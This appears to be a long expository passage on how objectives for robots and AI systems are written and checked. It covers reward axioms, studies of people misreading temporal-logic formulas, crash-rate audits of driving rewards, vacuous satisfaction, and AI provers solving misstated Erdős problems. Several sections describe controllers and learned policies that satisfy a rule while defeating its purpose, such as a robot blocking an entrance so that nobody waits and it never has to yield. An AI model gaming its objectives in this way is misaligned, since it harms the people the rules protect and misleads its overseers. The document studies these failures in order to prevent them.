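Bowling and colleagues defend a precise version of the reward hypothesis. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and ask what those preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. Four of their five conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory:

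- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing both options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** for a good, a middling and a bad option, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as good as the middling one.

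Their new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. If the same step comes before two possible futures, it multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward r and discount γ give every history a value u such that

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) · u(history)

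and the expected value of u ranks the gambles correctly. The discount may differ from step to step. Silviu Pitis had argued in 2019, from a similar set of axioms, that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference that people might consider rational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a related result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). They found that a plain sum of rewards is enough only if preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom, and that otherwise the agent needs a multiplier alongside the reward.

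An objective that no such reward can express must therefore break one of the axioms or one of the assumptions behind them. The scanning task breaks temporal γ-indifference because the robot should scan at B in the opposite direction to its scan at A, so the earlier scan reverses the preference about B. The axiom allows an earlier step to weaken that preference but not reverse it. "Safety first" breaks continuity, which requires some gamble between a fast delivery and an injury to be exactly as good as a slow, safe delivery. No gamble is, because it is worse than the slow delivery if there is any chance of injury and better if there is none.

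Cost limits can violate independence. Suppose the manager again tolerates the shortcut across the walkway on one trip in ten. The manager prefers always taking the detour to always taking the shortcut, because the latter exceeds the limit. Now suppose each option applies to only a tenth of the trips, and the robot takes the detour on the rest. The first mixture is still all detours, while the second takes the shortcut on one trip in ten. The second is faster and within the limit, so the manager prefers it. The preference has reversed, even though both options were mixed with the detour in the same proportion.

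### Unreasonable or ordinary?

Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that if preferences should satisfy independence and continuity, formalisms that go beyond scoring each trajectory and averaging may offer little benefit. The cost limit lends this argument some support. Under that limit, the robot's detours on other days can make today's shortcut acceptable, which is odd because they don't reduce the danger the shortcut poses to a pedestrian.

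The scanning task is compatible with all four of the classical axioms, so the argument does not count against it, and a manager who wants one scan of each side is not irrational. Bowling and colleagues note that those four axioms are enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history. Temporal γ-indifference lets the reward depend on the latest step alone. For the scanning task, the robot just needs a better record of what it has done. The wish about the fire exit is also ordinary, but it falls outside the axioms because they apply to preferences between histories, and a history need not show whether people could have left.

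Completeness is also more demanding than it looks. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals whose values people cannot compare or measure on a common scale. For example, a manager may have no view on how many late parcels are as bad as one bruised shin, but any reward function that covers both will set that number.

Some of the writing gap therefore comes from the language, and choosing the numbers more carefully will not close that part. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the result of Abel and colleagues as a limit of one way of representing goals, so a designer could still choose another. The manager could add memory for the scans, a separate limit for the shortcuts or a logic of possible futures for the fire exit.

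Even in a suitable language, the manager can write the wrong objective. The reward of +20 for delivery and −1 per step is easy to write, but it ranks cutting across a pedestrian's path above waiting. Some other reward function would make the best deterministic policy for this warehouse score highest, but the manager cannot use the proof that it exists to work out what that policy should do when a worker steps off the yellow paint to pick up a glove.

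## Can people tell whether a specification says what they mean?

A manager who cannot write a good objective might still be able to check one. An engineer could draft a formula or a reward function, and the manager could object if it allows something unwanted. This works only if people can tell what a specification allows by reading it.

Researchers often give readability as a reason for using formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence to support this claim. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic specifications. Three cited social science in support, and none tested whether anyone other than its own authors could interpret the formulas it produced.

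### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test themselves, with 62 adults. They recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Each participant saw a small grid on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Next to the grid was a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how blue could move. The participant chose one of three answers:

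- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game.
- No plan can satisfy the specification.
- Some plan satisfies the specification but loses the game.

Participants first received an explanation of the notation and practice questions with feedback. They earned money for each correct answer. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60.

On average, they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading them would have scored about 50%.

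The notation does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

Participants did much better on valid specifications, which guaranteed a win, than on faulty ones, which allowed a loss. They were right more often than wrong about the valid ones, but the reverse was true for the faulty ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

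A reader can easily make the same mistake with the warehouse rule, F delivered ∧ G ¬(person ∧ in_walkway). The reader might imagine a trip in which the robot waits for a packer to pass, crosses the walkway and delivers the box. This trip satisfies the formula and would please the manager, but the formula also allows the robot to deliver the box and then park in front of the fire exit. A reader has to consider every run that satisfies a specification before approving it, because a single bad run that the reader didn't think of would be enough reason to reject it.

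Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people who were familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases. People with greater familiarity tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

The design may have exaggerated the bias towards approval. A participant who saw that a specification was faulty but chose the wrong kind of fault got no credit, while recognising that a specification was valid was enough to get credit. However, Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from another study, which asked people to say yes or no to whether a single run satisfied a formula. Those participants had more trouble when the correct answer was no.

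### Does it help to show one's working?

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder before they answered in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. They used a simpler game, in which a player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications, this time choosing only between "valid" and "invalid".

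One group just approved or rejected a specification. Two other groups first had to draw routes that satisfied it, either three winning routes to approve it or one losing route to reject it. For one of these two groups, the software accepted only routes that satisfied the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, no checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
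| Draw routes, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not mean that people did better than in the first study, where guessing among three answers would score only 33%.

Three winning routes do not show that a losing route is impossible, so drawing them may have encouraged people to approve the specification. When the specification was faulty, people drew legal routes more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. So some people understood the rules well enough to draw legal routes but still reached the wrong conclusion. Others rejected a faulty specification by offering a losing route that it did not allow. In the group without checking, 34% of all routes broke the specification.

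Unlike the first study, this one found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications. The bias towards approval is therefore plausible but not firmly established, and its size may depend on how the question is asked.

One participant described a better way to check, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught and ask whether the specification would let it. A warehouse manager could likewise imagine a robot that obeys every word of the rule but wants to cause trouble. Software can also help people look for such cases. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how even researchers trained in logic used such a tool to correct their own formulas.

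### Common mistakes with temporal operators

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work in *Little Tricky Logic* after a robotics talk that briefly introduced linear temporal logic. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. Over two years, they tested four groups: 90 students, 57 students, 29 researchers who had used the logic, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The first group's answers helped them design the questions for the other groups. Most of those questions were about three coloured lights or a toy locomotive.

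These mistakes came up repeatedly:

| What people meant | A formula that says it | What they wrote or accepted | The difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once x happens, y holds from then on | G(x → G y) | G(x → y) | y may stop as soon as x does |
| Red is on exactly once | ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red) | F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | red may come on many times before the last |
| x holds until y happens, if it ever does | (x U y) ∨ G x | x U y | y has to happen |
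| x holds until y happens, and then x stops | x U (¬x ∧ y) | x U y | x may continue |
| x now and y at the next step | x ∧ X y | x ∧ y | both must hold now |
| Red stays on until it goes off | red U ¬red | (G red) U ¬red | true only if red is off at the first step |
| x happens at some point | F x | x | x has to hold at the first step |

The first mistake could injure someone. Suppose the manager wants the robot to stay still once anybody has pressed the emergency button. The formula G(pressed → stopped) allows it to drive off as soon as the person lets go.

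When translating formulas into English, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 researchers forgot that "until" requires the second event to happen. Two researchers and 15 students made the "exactly once" mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) extended the work to runs that end. They tested students in Britain and the United States, as well as people who had attended a specialist symposium on these logics or may have worked with attendees. In the table below, "reading" means putting a formula into English, and "writing" means turning English into a formula.

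| Group | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 31 US beginners, before a lecture | 48% | 66% |
| 24 US students, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |
| 22 British students, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 British students, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

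The groups answered different sets of questions, so the figures do not show that the British students knew more than the symposium respondents. But every group did worse at writing than at reading.

Neither study tested why people read formulas better than they wrote them. Readers may do better because they can see the operators, whereas writers have to notice when a sentence needs an "always" that ordinary English leaves out. The questions and marking may also explain some of the difference. "Blue will turn on" could mean that blue is on now or later, or that it changes from off to on, and 18 of the formulas from the 57 students fitted a reasonable reading that the researchers had not intended. The marking was also more lenient for readers. Someone who translates "red U green" as "red is on until green is on" gets it right, even if they mistakenly think the formula allows green never to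 come on.

Finite runs cause further misreadings. The formula G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) requires that whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the one after. Red can blink forever in an infinite run, but it can never come on in a finite one, because every red step needs another red step two steps later. Seven answers missed this and described a blinking light that needs a run of at least three steps.

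### Would trained people on a real project do better?

These experiments may underestimate how well people can check specifications, because the participants had a single session, few were specialists, and they were judging an unfamiliar game. A warehouse manager who knows the floor would probably think of the fire exit sooner than a volunteer would think of a losing route across a grid.

Training can help with the logic itself. After one lecture, the British students of 2023 correctly answered 92% of questions about ordinary linear temporal logic. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) present an online tutor that generates wrong answers from the known mistakes, for example by deleting an "always" from the correct formula. If a learner keeps making the same kind of mistake, the tutor explains the misunderstanding and sets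 more questions on it. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common mistake was a missing "always". Prasad and colleagues do not report whether people improved with practice.

People who know what the operators mean may still be unable to judge whether a formula guarantees the right outcome. Siu and colleagues note that specialists in formal methods rarely practise checking specifications by hand. They also cite experiments by Rick Vinter and colleagues, in which computer scientists trained in another formal language, Z, still used everyday shortcuts in reasoning. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than type of training. Siu and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from auditors and lawyers, who are used to looking for ways round a rule.

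The games were also simple enough that the researchers could tell participants exactly what counted as winning, which made the task easier. A manager has to compare the formula with a list of wishes that is still growing, and may approve a formula that permits something nobody has thought about. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people struggle to check such a simple intention, they will probably do worse with harder ones. That seems likely for people who are new to the task, but neither experiment tested people on work they knew well.

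### What crash rate would a reward accept?

A reward function doesn't contain operators like "until" that people can misread, but its consequences depend on how the rewards add up over a whole trajectory. Knox and colleagues examined these consequences in an audit of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They proposed eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward function, and studied ten of the publications in detail.

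One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. People could easily rank the two. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten publications, and in seven of those, the drive that ended in a crash scored higher.

The two remaining reward functions failed a stricter check, which asks how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. If q is the probability of a crash on each trip, the two choices are equally good when

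return for staying parked = (1 − q) · return for success + q · return for a crash

The warehouse robot earned +20 for a delivery and −1 per step, so a direct trip of 12 steps returned 8. Suppose that staying in the dock scores 0 and that a collision after six steps ends the trip. With no collision penalty, the crash scores −6, which is worse than 0, so the reward function passes the first check. But setting out and staying in the dock score the same on average when the collision probability q is 8/14, so the robot does better to set out unless it would hit somebody on more than about 57% of its trips.

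| Penalty for a collision | Crash rate at which staying in the dock becomes better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57%, or more than one trip in two |
| 100 | 7%, or about one trip in 14 |
| 800,000 | about one trip in 100,000 |

A penalty of 100 looks severe beside a delivery worth 20, so a manager who read the reward function might well approve it, but would be horrified by one collision in 14 trips.

Knox and colleagues converted the results for driving into kilometres per collision and compared them with rough estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

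The calculations behind these figures leave out discounting, although nearly all the publications used it in training. One of the nine described its task as a racing game, for which real-world safety is the wrong standard. The others were also research projects, and their designers may have chosen a mild collision penalty because a harsh one can teach a system that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they object to putting the milder penalty in the objective itself. They would set the penalty at its proper level in the true reward function, then start training with a smaller one and raise it as the driving improves.

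Other checks look for missing outcomes and for terms that reward a method instead of a result. A reward that omits the passengers' comfort scores a smooth ride and a violent one the same. One of the reward functions penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

### Judging a reward by watching the agent

Most of the designers had not checked their rewards this way. Eight sets of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used some form of trial and error. They chose a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched what it did and changed the weights or the terms until they liked the result.

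This shows a designer only how one algorithm behaves after a certain amount of training, which is weaker evidence than it seems. A bad reward function will look good if the agent has not yet learned that crashing earns more reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer after settling on a reward, and the extra training may change the behaviour they approved. Tuning a reward to suit one algorithm also makes later comparisons with other algorithms unfair.

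People can learn more about what they want by watching an agent act. If the warehouse robot delivers every box but frightens the packers, the manager may realise that keeping its distance from them matters and add that to the objective. Knox and colleagues approve of changes made for this reason. They object to changes meant only to help a particular agent learn better, unless the designer keeps them separate from the true reward.

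Outsiders would have had trouble checking these objectives. Only one of the ten publications examined in detail thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the authors. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) still found that driving research paid too little attention to reward design.

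These studies don't show whether formulas or rewards are easier to check. Siu, Hurley and their colleagues tested how well volunteers judged formulas someone else had written, while Knox and colleagues audited rewards specialists had written for their own experiments. A direct comparison would need people with similar training to check formulas and rewards written for the same intention, with the same number of faults and the same time to find them.

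## How can a formula be satisfied while its purpose is defeated?

A program that searches for a way to satisfy a formula may find a run that nobody pictured, because people who read the formula tend to picture the runs its author had in mind. Rules of the form "if this happens, do that" are especially easy to satisfy in an unwanted way.

Suppose the manager adds a rule that whenever a person is waiting to use the walkway, the robot eventually yields:

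G(waiting → F yields)

An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. If the robot parks across the entrance so that nobody can reach the walkway, "waiting" is never true, and the formula holds forever even though the robot never yields to anyone. This is vacuous satisfaction, which means that a formula is trivially true, here because the robot prevents the condition that would trigger its duty. A robot that also has to deliver boxes could block the entrance with a pallet and keep working.

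The rule also holds vacuously on a public holiday, when nobody comes in, and the manager has no objection to that. The formula cannot distinguish the holiday from the case with the pallet, because nobody waits in either. Adding a rule against parking at the entrance would still let the robot use the pallet, or drive so aggressively that people take another route.

### Checking for vacuous satisfaction

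Engineers who verify chip designs know this problem well, because many of their requirements look like "every request is eventually granted". If a wiring mistake prevents any request from arriving, the design meets that requirement perfectly. The engineers therefore check whether a pass is vacuous by replacing part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and running the verification again. In the warehouse rule, they would replace "F yields" with "false":

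G(waiting → false), which is equivalent to G ¬waiting

If the system also satisfies this formula, nobody ever waits, so the system would have passed the original check whether or not the robot yields to people who wait. The engineers can also use the tool to look for a witness, which here is a run where somebody waits and the robot then yields. If no such run exists, something is wrong with the design, the formula or the model of the surroundings.

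A specification can also have a fault of this kind before anyone builds a system. In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, Ehlers and Raman (2014) describe inherent vacuity, where part of a specification makes no difference to whether any system satisfies it. For example, if another rule already makes the robot yield once a minute, the rule about waiting adds nothing. They note that this often results from a mistake. Another check is to delete an assumption about the environment and see whether a controller can still meet the requirements. If it can, the designer may have added the assumption to make up for a badly written requirement. Ehlers and Raman built a tool that runs several such checks and produces a report automatically, but they acknowledge that it cannot detect an engineer's misunderstanding of what the system is for.

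Vacuity checks also miss partial blocking. If the robot blocks the entrance on most days but lets one person through each month, a witness exists and the rule passes the check. To catch this, the manager would have to compare how often people wait at the walkway with and without the robot on the floor.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

The clearest examples come from reactive synthesis, in which a program computes a controller from a formula and a model of the environment, without training. The designer writes assumptions A about the environment and guarantees G that the controller must provide. The program looks for a controller that makes A → G true however the environment behaves.

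Most tasks need some assumptions. If a pedestrian may stand on the walkway forever, and it is the only route, no robot can guarantee both that it will deliver the box and that it will stay off the walkway while someone is on it. So the designer assumes that people always leave eventually (A) and requires the robot to meet both goals (G) under that assumption, written A → G. But this formula is also true whenever A is false, so a controller that can influence its environment can satisfy it equally well by achieving G or by making A false.

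*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows how this can happen in a maze with six cells. A robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A second robot, which the designer does not control, moves around the same maze, and both have to pass through the two middle cells. The task would be impossible if the second robot stopped there for good, so the designer assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners and therefore always leaves the middle eventually.

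The intended strategy is for the first robot to wait until the second has passed and then go. Slugs, a standard synthesis tool, found a different strategy. When the second robot has moved to the upper part of the maze, the first drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the first robot doesn't have to do anything else to satisfy the formula. If the second robot delays at the start, the first parks in the middle passage instead. Majumdar and colleagues say that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies.

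The tools already use a stricter kind of implication. As Ehlers and Raman explain, a controller must not violate its guarantees before the environment has violated its assumptions. A later violation by the environment therefore can't excuse an earlier one by the controller, but this rule doesn't prevent the controller from causing the environment to violate an assumption first.

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called non-conflictingness: at every point in every run, the environment must still be able to fulfil its recurring assumptions. The robot in the corner violates this requirement as soon as it commits to staying there, because the second robot can then never reach that corner. With the new requirement, their algorithm produced the intended strategy, in which both robots keep visiting their corners.

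Majumdar and colleagues could not simply add a clause to the formula, because the requirement concerns what could happen as well as what does happen. They changed the synthesis algorithm instead. Its worst-case computing time still grows with the square of the number of states, like the standard algorithm's.

The repair protects only what the designer has listed as an assumption. If the warehouse assumptions include packers but not visitors, the robot may still shut out visitors. The repair also requires only that the environment can fulfil its assumptions, not that it can do so easily, so a robot that makes people wait twenty minutes before leaving them a gap still meets the requirement.

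### The forklift that stopped

Maoz and Ringert (2016) ran into the same problem with a real machine in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*. They wanted a Lego forklift to keep carrying cargo between stations without hitting anything. They wrote these requirements in GR(1), a fragment of linear temporal logic that allows fast synthesis, and loaded the resulting controller onto the forklift. In some situations, the forklift stopped and never moved again.

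Two assumptions in an early version of the specification explain why:

- While the forklift is stationary, the reading of its station sensor does not change.
- If the forklift drives forward, it eventually leaves the station.

Both assumptions are sensible descriptions of the world. Now suppose the forklift drives forward and is still on the station one step later. The second assumption requires the sensor to eventually report that the forklift has left. But if the forklift then stops for good, the first assumption prevents the reading from ever changing. The environment cannot satisfy both assumptions, so the forklift no longer has to deliver anything.

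Maoz and Ringert worked this out from labels in the controller, not by watching the forklift. Their tool labelled every transition with the reason for including it and the relevant line of the specification. A transition could fulfil a recurring goal, make progress towards one, or prevent the environment from fulfilling one of its own. The transitions that led to the permanent stop were labelled with the third reason and the assumption about leaving the station. Maoz and Ringert then rewrote that assumption.

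Some assumptions in the final specification include an exception. For example, one assumption is that a loaded forklift driving forward will eventually find a station unless it stops or reverses. If the forklift stops, the assumption holds even if no station is ever found, so the forklift gains nothing by stopping.

This controller had only 80 states, but the final versions had 3,412 and 2,888, too many to inspect by hand. Maoz and Ringert wanted a tool that would find such cases automatically. They pointed to a test Klein and Pnueli had proposed for whether a system can force its environment to break an assumption.

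Assumptions can also fail even when the controller does not cause the failure. In a version of the forklift that read its sensors continuously, the station sensor sometimes falsely detected a station. The forklift stopped to unload, but the next reading showed no station. This broke the first assumption, that the reading would not change while the forklift was stationary, and the forklift kept stopping in an endless loop.

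A more dangerous failure arose because the engineers had assumed that the forklift would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. When an obstacle was at the limit of the distance sensor's range, the sensor repeatedly detected and lost it, which counted as several obstacles. After that, the forklift drove forward without stopping for any obstacle. The formula A → G is satisfied whatever the controller does once A is false, so this behaviour complied with the specification just as much as stopping would have.

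### From synthesised controllers to learned ones

A synthesis program works from a complete model, so it can find a way to satisfy a formula while defeating its purpose even when that takes a long series of precise moves, whereas a learning system usually finds only what it happens to try. If the warehouse robot never pushes a pallet in front of the entrance during training, it cannot learn that this satisfies the rule about yielding.

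Once the learner has found the trick, though, training may favour it. Suppose a robot that yields properly has a 97% chance of getting through a day without breaking the rule, because its camera sometimes misses a person who is waiting. A robot that blocks the entrance satisfies the rule every day. A synthesis program that had to guarantee the formula would reject yielding, and a learner that maximises the probability of satisfying it would also end up blocking the entrance, even if the difference in reliability were small. Rewards can lead to the same result, for example if the robot is penalised each time it fails to yield but not for keeping people away.

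Designers of learning systems usually build their assumptions into the simulator instead of writing them out as a formula. For example, they may program simulated pedestrians to always move on after a few seconds. As with the forklift controller, nothing in the objective then determines what the learned policy does when a real pedestrian stays put.

The method that explained the forklift case does not work for neural networks. The synthesis tool could label each transition because it had computed the controller from the individual lines of the specification. Training a neural network leaves no such record, so engineers can test whether the network keeps people from waiting, but they cannot look up which clause led it to do so.

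### A contract that the empty list satisfies

A formula without any "if" about the environment can also have trivial solutions, because its author left something out. An example comes from Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer writes a contract for each piece of code and a verifier tries to prove that the code fulfils it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses a contract that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a function that should return the elements two lists have in common. It has two conditions:

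- If x is in the result, then x is in both input lists.
- The result contains no duplicates.

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions, and Dafny's verifier would accept it, even though expert reviewers had labelled this contract "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the contract allows the intended answer, [2, 3], but also [2], [3] and [].

The correction replaces a single arrow with a double one, so that the first condition reads "x is in the result *if and only if* x is in both input lists". An automated check that tries wrong outputs exposed the fault, and the same evaluation found other specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled.

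Like the volunteers who judged plans for capture the flag, the reviewers may have pictured a correct function and not looked for a bad one that also satisfies the contract. Even the corrected version doesn't specify the order of the result, so [3, 2] is allowed. This matters only if the rest of the program relies on the list's order.

### Mathematical statements as objectives

An AI system that proves theorems also has a written objective, which is the statement it must prove or disprove. Checking the result can be very reliable. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the statement does not match the question mathematicians had in mind, a proof can pass every check and still leave that question unanswered.

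Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often this happened in one large trial. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia attempted the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia's own checker picked out 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians graded them and reached a clear verdict on 200:

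| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, and for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 did not address the intended question. Feng and colleagues call these 50 "mathematically vacuous", and many of them were trivial. Usually the cause was a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. The website lists the conventions it follows, but nobody had given that list to Aletheia. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition. Problem 75 was non-trivial as worded, and the website had copied it faithfully from one of Erdős's papers. After Aletheia solved it, outside experts pointed out that the wording in the paper was wrong.

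These figures are a poor measure of how good AI is at mathematics today. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, partly because the 13 include answers that Aletheia found in existing publications. Only four of the 13 seemed new, and Feng and colleagues thought none of these would make a research paper alone. Provers have since become far stronger. In May 2026, an OpenAI system disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts this among the results that mark a turning point for AI in research mathematics.

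The ratio of 13 to 63 mainly reflects how the problems were stated. Aletheia worked from ordinary mathematical prose, and a better prover given the same prose and no list of conventions could produce more correct proofs of the wrong thing. It might also be better at guessing what Erdős meant, so the ratio could change. Formal proof would not have helped to identify the intended meaning. Joseph Myers, writing in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2026), observed that formalising the answers could help to separate the 137 flawed ones from the 63 correct ones, but would do much less to show whether the 63 proved anything interesting.

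### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124. Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers called bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

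Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives two versions of the problem. Erdős's 1997 version includes d⁰ among the powers of each base d, so each base supplies a 1. A 1996 version by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li excludes the smallest powers and requires that the bases have no common factor. Aristotle solved the 1997 version.

That version has a short solution, which uses a known result called Brown's criterion. List all the available powers in increasing order. If the list starts with 1, and each number in it is at most one more than the sum of all the numbers before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. To see that this applies, take any number x in the list that is larger than 1. The powers of a base d that are smaller than x, including d⁰, add up to at least

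(x − 1)/(d − 1)

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most one more than the sum of the smaller numbers, as the criterion requires.

The argument fails without the 1s. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no selection from it adds up to 5, 6 or 8. Aristotle's proof does not answer the much harder question of whether such gaps eventually stop. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof within hours.

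According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the Google DeepMind collection that the statement came from, the Lean version originally had a separate fault, an extra hypothesis that nobody had intended. This could have made the proof worthless even for the 1997 wording, but Aristotle's proof did not use the extra hypothesis.

### What "density" means in problem 741

Problem 741 concerns a set A of whole numbers and the set A + A, which contains every sum of two members of A. If A + A has positive density, can one always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density?

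The density of a set is the value that the fraction of whole numbers up to n belonging to the set approaches as n grows. Some sets have no exact density because this fraction never settles on one value. For example, numbers with an odd number of digits make up about 91% of the numbers below 1,000 but only 9% of those below 10,000, and the fraction keeps swinging between roughly those two values. For such sets, mathematicians use the upper density, the highest value the fraction keeps returning to, or the lower density, the lowest such value.

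Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741* has a separate Lean statement for each reading, and they have had different fates:

| Reading of "positive density" | Can one always split A? |
|---|---|
| Exact density | no, as DeepMind's prover showed |
| Upper density | yes, as the same prover showed |
| Lower density | still open, according to Adamczewski and Bloom |

The exact reading is the most literal. It requires the sums from each part to make up a positive share of the whole numbers and, less obviously, requires that share to settle on a single value. A split can therefore fail just because the share keeps fluctuating. Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved. That is a judgement about what Erdős meant, which no proof checker could have made.

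People noticed the vagueness in problem 728 while the AI work was under way. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's wording was vague and Erdős's intention unclear when Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026. Another Aristotle run produced a new formal proof two days later, and the problem now counts as fully resolved.

### Finding the bad statements

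*Formal Conjectures* sorts unfaithful statements by where the fault arose. In a translation fault, the original text was accurate and explicit, but the Lean version differs from it. An underspecified statement comes from text that was accurate but left out a detail, such as the kind of density. In a source fault, the original text did not match what its author intended, as with the missing hypothesis in problem 124. Translation faults belong to the translation gap, and the other two belong to the writing gap.

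By the time of the paper, contributors had fixed 291 unfaithful statements in a collection of 7,559. At least 83% of the faults were in translation, although experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics had reviewed every contribution. An audit of 100 statements used for testing provers found 14 unfaithful ones. Half of these were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended, so a prover could get credit without proving the full claim.

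Provers are now among the best tools for finding such faults. DeepMind regularly runs its provers on the whole collection, and people who inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly find errors in the statements. An unexpectedly easy success is therefore a reason to reread the objective. The warehouse manager could do the same when a robot suddenly satisfies its formula on every run.

In September 2026, a proof concerning a much larger prize raised the question of what the problem's formal statement was for. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by one of its AI systems, along with a Lean version, that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution. Its official statement lists four alternatives, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. OpenAI's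 system proved the two that allow an external force to act on the fluid. The Lean statement came from the DeepMind collection and predated the proof, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof.

Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most experts had cared about the case without a force. The proof relies on a very contrived force, unlike anything in nature, and three mathematicians soon proved that the method cannot work without it. One expert told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not. Others disagree that the force is a loophole. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach, points out that all known fluids are subject to some external force. The official statement explicitly allows a force, so this is a weaker example than problem 124, whose author left out a condition by mistake.

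### What does a proof of compliance guarantee?

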